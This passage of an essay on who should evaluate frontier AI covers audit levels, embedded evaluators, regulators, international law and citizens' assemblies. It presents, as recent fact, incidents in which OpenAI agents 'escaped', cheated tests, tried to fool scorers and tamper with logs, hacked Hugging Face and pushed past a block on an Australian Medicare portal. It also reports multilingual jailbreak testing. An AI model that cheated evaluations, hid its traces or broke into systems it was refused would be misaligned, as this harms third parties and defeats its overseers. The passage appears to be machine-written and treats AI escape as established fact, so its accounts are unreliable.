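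Some evaluators publish their full reports. Other evaluations are only mentioned in the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, with little detail about how the evaluator reached the result. Even a very careful test can end with no public result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Encryption let AVERI run unused test questions on Google's model without either side handing its material to the other. AVERI graded the answers on its own, gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. This was a small pilot to show that such a test was possible, so perhaps nobody expected a score, but people outside the company still did not learn whether the model was safe.

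After the evaluation, the developer decides whether to launch, and the evaluator generally has no power to stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" well before that decision. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a stronger procedure. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions and what it does with unreleased models.

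The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What it involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system | The best existing practice in January 2026; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
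| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider view of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

The grades would stop companies from using the word "audited" to obscure how thorough an audit was. At present the word could mean a week of sending prompts to a model or months of reading internal logs. The grades also show that every audit possible today depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

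The proposed rules on independence first require disclosure of financial relationships. An auditor who owned shares in a developer would gain from a successful launch. Disclosure would let readers discount that auditor's verdict, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. The paper's broader requirement that auditors be free from commercial influence would seem to rule out such holdings. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Cooling-off periods would require a wait before an auditor could take a job in the industry or someone from the industry could become an auditor. People who hope to work for a company may go easy on it, and people who have just left one may assess their own work.

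The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation.

Several of the paper's contributors work for AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would have more work if companies adopted the paper's advice. The advice may still be right, and evaluators probably know best how to evaluate AI systems. But they shouldn't be the only people consulted on how much evaluation companies need, just as accountants shouldn't be the only people consulted on how many financial audits companies need.

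### Six days at OpenAI

The most prominent case so far for outside evaluators is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Hugging Face was therefore an outsider, because it could not have bought that model.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour, and that their work would inform its own technical report. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total. (The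 magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is worth remembering when reading its criticism.)

OpenAI also chose the period to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. The web version of the investigators' report gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July.

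Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis of what AI agents had done to other AI agents, and checked what they could. The investigators said these agents had much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers.

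Even so, they found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own test environment, had used an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that within four hours the agents had worked out a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

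*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August and ran to 91 pages. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt begin by stating that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they explicitly note it.

This is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes let unflattering findings out. But investigators can vouch only for what happened to the material they saw, and the chosen dates limit the study to one week in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and a study of one week provides little evidence for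 or against it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover. Besides establishing what the agents did, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. Full access to the logs would have helped, but more time and access would not be enough. Greenblatt admitted afterwards that there was a lack of good approaches for understanding what many agents are doing together.

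### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access. He saw them as key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they claim. On the same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

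Charnock and colleagues published a design for such arrangements later that month. It would extend the on-site inspection already used in nuclear power, banking and meat production to AI developers. An evaluator would get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar risk assessments, including access to internal systems, documents and conversations with staff. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request.

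The evaluators would cover at least three subjects:

- whether the company's monitoring notices harmful behaviour by its own agents, and whether anybody acts on the warnings
- what its security controls stop those agents from doing, and whether the agents can get around them
- whether its models remain aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend, throughout training and use.

These subjects cover what happens inside the company before a model has customers. Both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's earlier break-ins began there.

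Under the design, the evaluator would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body and, as the practice matured, to a government.

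A developer might worry that on-site evaluators will expose its secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators on site will see more sensitive material, some of it by accident. But the company can supervise people in its own offices and limit what they take away, which is harder once it has sent files to outside computers. Cooling-off periods would also reduce the risk that an evaluator takes what they have learned to a rival.

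The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, backed embedded evaluation in an open letter that set out minimum conditions for making it credible. One condition is that companies rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members qualify, given who funds them and how many of their staff used to work for AI companies.

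Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-September that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that the company admits no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trying out "elements" of embedded evaluation at the nonprofits' own expense.

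### Three dismissals

Soon after making this promise, around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

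OpenAI rejects this account. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI didn't publish details.

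Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a company can have a genuine leak to deal with and can also find a leak convenient. The effect on evaluations may be much the same either way. Employees who know of a problem now have to consider whether they could be fired for describing it to an evaluator, and they don't know exactly what they are allowed to say. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

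### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that its models could secretly work against their developers, and to judge whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

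The published terms fall well short of the design by Charnock and colleagues.

| | The September design | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Information | Whatever the evaluator requests, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse | An agreed selection; OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
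| Staff | Access like that of an employee doing similar work | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Two from Apollo; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Sensitive information only; the evaluator says whether cuts are material | Apollo's terms are similar, and rule out cuts made simply because a finding is unfavourable |

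Apollo's terms for conversations with staff are stricter. If an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is a reasonable way to keep rumors out of the report, but the public could learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something without learning what the engineer said.

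Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators need to interview employees because "they tell you what you're missing". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had that job in mind when he made the original pledge.

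OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. So the November agreements may be a cautious start, and they are an improvement on sending prompts to a model for four days. But they don't give evaluators the employee-level access that Altman pledged.

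### Harms that fall outside the evaluators' remit

Suppose OpenAI kept the pledge in full, and an embedded evaluator could rule out a rate above 2,000 incidents per million tasks. Someone would still have to decide whether the agent's benefits to its customers justify as many as 2,000 break-ins at organisations that never bought it. More tests would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't determine how many break-ins are acceptable.

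Many evaluators also look only for particular kinds of harm. METR concentrates on the loss of control over AI agents and SecureBio on biology. The safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes deal with severe harms such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader audits that would include ordinary errors that hurt third parties and social effects such as addiction to AI, but companies do not yet routinely adopt such audits.

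Evaluators have good reasons to start with catastrophes. Nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic afterwards, and a few dozen organisations can't test for everything. But losses like those of the 10,000 people in the million-person example aren't catastrophes in this sense, and none of the four evaluators at OpenAI has the job of estimating them.

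## Governments and international bodies

A legislature can assign someone to estimate ordinary losses among people who never dealt with OpenAI, a job that none of the company's four evaluators has. It can also order the company to hand over whatever that job requires.

### The case for a public judge

A private evaluator can see only what its contract allows, but a public agency can be given the legal power to demand documents, set the length of a test and penalise a company that refuses. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and a regulator with that power could have required twenty.

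Governments' power to compel disclosure matters most for facts that only the developer has. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored how fully each covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The scores don't measure the quality of the testing. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. But third parties can't work out a data centre's emissions or the conditions of the people who label training data unless the company discloses some information.

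Employees of AI developers told Reuel and colleagues why developers publish so little. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Of these reasons, people outside the market can rely only on regulation.

A public agency is also funded by taxes, so it doesn't depend on the developer for fees or repeat business. It answers to citizens, which matters because choosing a risk threshold means deciding who may be exposed to which risks and for whose benefit. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, a power they don't have over OpenAI's board.

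### What the British, American and European bodies can demand

These advantages depend on the law, and the best-known public evaluators differ a great deal in what the law gives them.

| Body | What it can demand | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Nothing; it tests models that developers agree to share | It has no penalty to impose |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing; it also works through voluntary agreements | It has no penalty to impose |
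| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model, including its source code | The European Commission can fine the developer |

Voluntary arrangements can give an agency more access than any ordinary customer has. AISI, for example, has tested models with the developers' misuse filters switched off. But a developer that dislikes the results can be less helpful next time, so an agency that cannot compel access has some of the same reasons as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with developers.

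The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. If the documents they supply aren't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

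The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process.
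- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since a small update to a safe model may not need a new outside test and an unqualified evaluator helps no one. But the developer first judges whether the new model is similar enough to the old one, and it also picks the evaluator. The Code is voluntary, too. Meta declined to sign it and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

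The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Act concerns effects on the EU's market and on people in the EU. A hospital in Nairobi may benefit if a developer makes its model safer for everyone in order to comply with EU rules, but the EU's AI Office has no duty to ask what the model might do in Kenya.

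### Whose residents count

That limit also applies outside Europe. The best argument for having public bodies judge harm is that they answer to citizens, but most people outside a developer's market are citizens of other countries.

Suppose that 400,000 of the million people in the example live in the developer's country, including all the customers, and that 6,000 of the 10,000 people who lose out live abroad.

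| | Customers | Outsiders who gain | Outsiders who lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | 200,000 | 196,000 | 4,000 | +596,000 |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 594,000 | 6,000 | −1,806,000 |

Even an honest, well-informed home government has reason to approve the deployment, because its residents gain a total of 596,000 units. A government elsewhere would reject the system based on the same measurements, but the developer doesn't need its permission.

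A government may also want its own developers to outcompete foreign ones. In the Mail & Guardian opinion article *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah describes American fears that binding rules would weaken American firms while China advanced. He notes that an executive order of June 2026 rejected "overly burdensome regulation". When the Commerce Department set up CAISI in 2025, it asked the centre both to test models and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An Australian or Kenyan official has reason to consider the second task when reading one of the centre's reports.

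Governments also use AI on people who have no vote. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of European border and asylum systems, which use AI to check identities and assess whether applicants are credible. A mistake could send someone back to persecution. The state that buys the system benefits from quicker decisions and would also judge whether the system is safe enough.

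When a developer's home government blocks a dangerous model to protect its own residents, it also protects people abroad. That protection is unreliable when the gains are at home and the losses are abroad.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Australia was the affected state in a 2026 incident. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released in parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and read internal files.

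Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the Medicare web portal had blocked OpenAI's agent and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

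The delay in reporting the breach worried ministers more than the damage it did. After a review of billions of test and training runs, OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

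Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day, after a ministerial aide asked whether anybody had told it. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected it.

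The government wasn't in a hurry to publish either, which shows that officials aren't always eager to inform the citizens they answer to. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to say nothing in public unless both sides consented.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have spoken up sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Australia depended on the developer to tell it about the breach, as did the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

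Australia had no part in deciding whether the agent was safe enough to connect to the internet. Its AI Safety Institute had no role in OpenAI's internal tests. A law requiring approval before sale would not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't selling this agent.

A reporting deadline might have led OpenAI to report the breach sooner. Australia is considering compulsory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome them. The EU's Code already gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know of it. On that timetable, OpenAI would have written by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. However, a breach this small might not count as "serious", and reports under the Code go to European authorities.

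Australia also has more influence over OpenAI than many countries do. The company has customers and staff there, and it sent Kwon from the United States to answer questions. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It would presumably also email an organisation in a country where it has few customers, but that country's parliament might find it harder to get the company to send someone to a hearing.

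### What international law says about harm across borders

Governments have long argued over damage that crosses borders. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible to the United States for damage that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had done to land in Washington State.

Such cases gave rise to a general duty of due diligence. A state must use the means available to it to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage in another state. The duty concerns the state's conduct, so damage alone doesn't prove a breach. A state that passes suitable rules, enforces them and monitors private companies may have met this duty even if an accident happens.

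The Espoo Convention of 1991 turns part of this duty into a procedure. Its parties are mostly European and Central Asian states, plus Canada. Suppose one of them wants to allow a nuclear power station near a border:

1. It notifies any state that the project is likely to harm significantly, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public.
2. The affected state says whether it wants to take part.
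3. The developer or the home state documents the likely effects, ways to reduce them and reasonable alternatives, including not building where appropriate.
4. People in the affected area abroad get the same opportunity to comment as people at home.
5. The two governments discuss how to reduce or avoid the harm.
6. The home state decides, takes the comments into account and sends the other state its decision with reasons.

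A state that thinks its neighbour has overlooked it can ask for information. If the two disagree about whether significant harm is likely, the first state can take that question to an inquiry commission. It cannot veto the project.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered these duties in its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that separates it from Argentina, though only one was built there. A 1975 treaty between the two countries required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before going ahead. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not done so and that the mills would pollute the river.

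The court found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify. It found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river, because Argentina had not proved that the mill was causing harmful pollution. The court considered its declaration of the procedural breach a sufficient remedy and let the mill keep running.

The court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards. But general international law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, so the court left that to the state where the project is located. It also found that the agreements Argentina relied on didn't oblige Uruguay to consult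 the people living nearby.

Experts working for the two governments had disagreed about the pollution. Two dissenting judges thought the court should have appointed its own experts instead of weighing the parties' competing reports. The same problem would arise if an AI developer's evaluator and a foreign government's evaluator disagreed about a model.

### What would carry over to AI

The duty of due diligence is the best fit, since it already covers a government's supervision of private companies. Australia could ask what rules the United States had for internal agents with internet access, and who was checking that OpenAI followed them. But a breach that Australia's deputy prime minister called minor may not count as "significant" damage. The *Pulp Mills* rules also concern the environment, and states disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government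 experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm. The American government also probably didn't know about the agent in June.

The Espoo Convention's procedure is a good model in some respects. Without a new theory of AI risk, a developer's home government could tell other states about a planned release, publish the risk assessment, accept comments from abroad and explain its decision. It could also keep monitoring the system and pass on reports of incidents within days.

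However, the Espoo Convention depends on knowing in advance which neighbour is in danger. This is possible for a power station, because it stays in one place and the wind blows mostly in known directions. But an AI agent can reach a server in any country, and nobody could have identified the Medicare portal as at risk beforehand. Espoo also excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature", and a home government can't hold separate talks with nearly 200 states every time a company trains a model. It might instead consult regional groups or set aside a few places for states without developers of their own.

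An assessment for a power station can take years, but developers release new models every few months and use them internally before that. To keep up, one assessment could cover a type of activity, such as running internal agents with open internet access, rather than each model.

Enforcement would be weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, as Argentina and Uruguay, the parties to *Pulp Mills*, had done in their treaty. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and it signed but never ratified the Espoo Convention. Even a successful case could end as *Pulp Mills* did, with the court finding that the home state should have warned its neighbour but not ordering it to stop the activity.

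*Pulp Mills* lets the home state decide what an environmental impact assessment must cover. If the same rule applied to AI, the government with the most to gain from a deployment would decide which harms to foreigners were worth testing for.

### Market access, an agency and a UN panel

Affected states could use access to their customers, rather than international courts, to influence developers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would let a developer into their combined markets only if it accepted pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

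Countries have more leverage over a developer when they act together. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs 300,000 units and spares 6,000 people. Suppose the developer can collect the full 2,000,000 that its model is worth to its customers. A country with 5 per cent of those customers is worth 100,000 to the developer, which would leave rather than pay for the safeguard. Four such countries acting together are worth 400,000, so the developer pays. If the safeguard changes the model itself, people outside the coalition also benefit, including those in countries where the developer sells nothing.

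However, a developer might add the safeguard only to accounts within the coalition, and a criminal elsewhere could then use the unprotected version to attack a hospital inside it. The coalition would have to set conditions for the developer's products everywhere, and also for the developer's internal agents, or it would miss cases like Medicare. Its members would have to stay united while each was tempted to make its own deal for early access to a new model. They could also expect complaints from the United States, which, Cyprus Mail notes, had already criticized Australia's social media rules.

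LaForge and Orr note that more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. An agency that answered to all its members could in principle count losses in Kenya as heavily as those in California. Much would depend on its voting rules and whether it could enter a laboratory without the home government's consent. A market coalition needs no such consent, so it may be easier to start.

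An older proposal would have coordinated evaluators without a new public authority. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggested an international consortium of developers and third-party evaluators that would set priorities, accredit evaluators and divide the work. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators might compete by lowering their standards, and that those working with frontier developers were looking only at extreme risks. Their incomplete list from September 2023 names six evaluators, all American or British. A consortium could spread the work more widely, but it would give developers a say in who judged them.

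The United Nations comes closest to including everybody. In 2024 an advisory body to its Secretary-General proposed seven measures, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a standards exchange and a global fund for AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's task is to summarise the evidence every year, informing policy without prescribing it.

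The panel can help with measurement by pointing out which harms and regions researchers have neglected. It can't order a developer to share a model, and it doesn't set a threshold. Ohemeng-Boamah wants African governments to use the UN to press for more, including compulsory incident reports, compatible safety tests, evaluators with meaningful access and a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories. He argues that these countries mostly use frontier models rather than build them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the damage from fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. He gives no figures for that share.

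Governments would still speak for their populations in all of these bodies, so some people would prefer to put the question to a global citizens' assembly.

### Whose harms the tests look for

A network of national AI institutes has tried to extend model testing to more of the world. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise, led by Singapore in early 2025, that tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English.

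The institutes tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Another AI model graded the answers. People who knew the languages then checked the grades and overruled the model when they disagreed with it.

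On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In each of Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. However, both models protected privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

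The automated grader did worse than one might expect from these averages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on nearly 19 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and almost 11 per cent in Mandarin. The figure was between 6 and 9 per cent for Korean, French and Farsi, and no more than 5 per cent for the other four languages.

Most often, a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. A laboratory without Japanese speakers would have misjudged nearly one in five Japanese answers and might not have noticed.

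These results are suggestive at best, because the institutes ran the tests only once in each language, had few people check each language, and used models well behind the frontier. Translation also caused problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone illegally copy a T.S. Eliot poem, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewers worked.

A later exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Because of the earlier problems, the institutes used two automated graders instead of one, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Disagreement with human reviewers still ranged from 15 to 41 per cent, depending on the grader, and in most categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

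Those last figures are from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), who used the published reports of the network's three joint tests, including a pilot in 2024, to record what each institute did.

| Recorded part in the three tests | Institutes | Tests in which they led or designed something new |
|---|---|---|
| Led every test and ran models each time | Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three |
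| Led one test and ran models in it | Japan and the United States | One each |
| Never led, but ran models at least once | Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Two each for Australia and France, one for South Korea, none for the EU AI Office |
| Never led, with no record of running models | Kenya and Canada | One for Kenya, none for Canada |

Kenya, the network's only African member, checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual test. It also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the test of agents, which gave it some influence over which harms the network looked for. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the lead institutes set the framework for scoring them. The reports give Kenya no right to rerun the tests.

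Canada is rich and has no recorded runs either, so money can't be the whole explanation. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles. Adan and colleagues say that "not documented" doesn't mean absent, and a report can leave out work that an institute did.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They examined who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing power, money and access to models. African teams reached what the study calls high independence in only two projects, and in both the teams controlled the design and the resources. Teams that controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence. Part of this pattern is true by definition, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few to test the pattern statistically.

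However, the two successful projects cost little. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation paid for. South African universities used volunteers, their own computers and some paid cloud services. In a third project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which did all the analysis on one standard graphics card, so the cost of equipment can't explain why the hospitals were left out of the analysis.

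Adan and colleagues, citing Reuel and colleagues, say that people from the Global South, roughly the world's poorer regions, are underrepresented among evaluators. Reuel and colleagues also found that third parties mostly studied American models, followed by Chinese ones. This is probably because those models are the most widely used. An American model can get plenty of scrutiny without anyone examining how criminals might use it in Kiswahili.

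To change this, Adan and colleagues want every institute in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part, including the scoring. Kenya could then decide which kinds of fraud to test for and repeat the test when a new model came out. It would also need access before release. None of the twelve African projects documents such access, so their findings came too late to affect the developer's decision to launch.

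## Representative assemblies of the people affected

If Kenya's AI institute could test a model for fraud in Kiswahili before its release, it would learn roughly how much fraud to expect. But the test couldn't determine how much fraud Kenyans should have to put up with, because that depends on people's values. Some political theorists therefore want the people who bear a risk to help set the risk threshold. They often favour a citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen by lot to resemble a population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

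### The case for asking the people at risk

*Crossed Wires* (2026), a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, puts the complaint in terms of consent. It quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without asking them. Requiring everyone's consent would be too demanding, because any one of the million people in the example could then stop a deployment that helped all the others. It is more realistic to give the people affected a share in the decision.

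The argument for giving people at risk a share in this judgment rests on the premise that technical skill doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. If nobody is an expert on that question, the people who will be harmed by a wrong answer have a better claim to decide it than those who will profit. They may also know more about the harm. A nurse, for instance, can describe what happens on a ward when the computers are down for a week.

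A legislature could set the threshold instead, but it answers to its own residents, and many of the people at risk live abroad. Opinion polls are cheaper than assemblies and reach more people. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five American polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites another in which 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while the country put safeguards in place. But these answers don't show where to set the threshold, and polls give only broad indications of what people would support (Frazier, 2026, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*). Members of an assembly have time to consider harder questions, such as whether to spend 300,000 units on a safeguard that spares 6,000 people.

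Many people may not want to judge the harm themselves, though. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues for more public input but also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails.

### Who counts as affected

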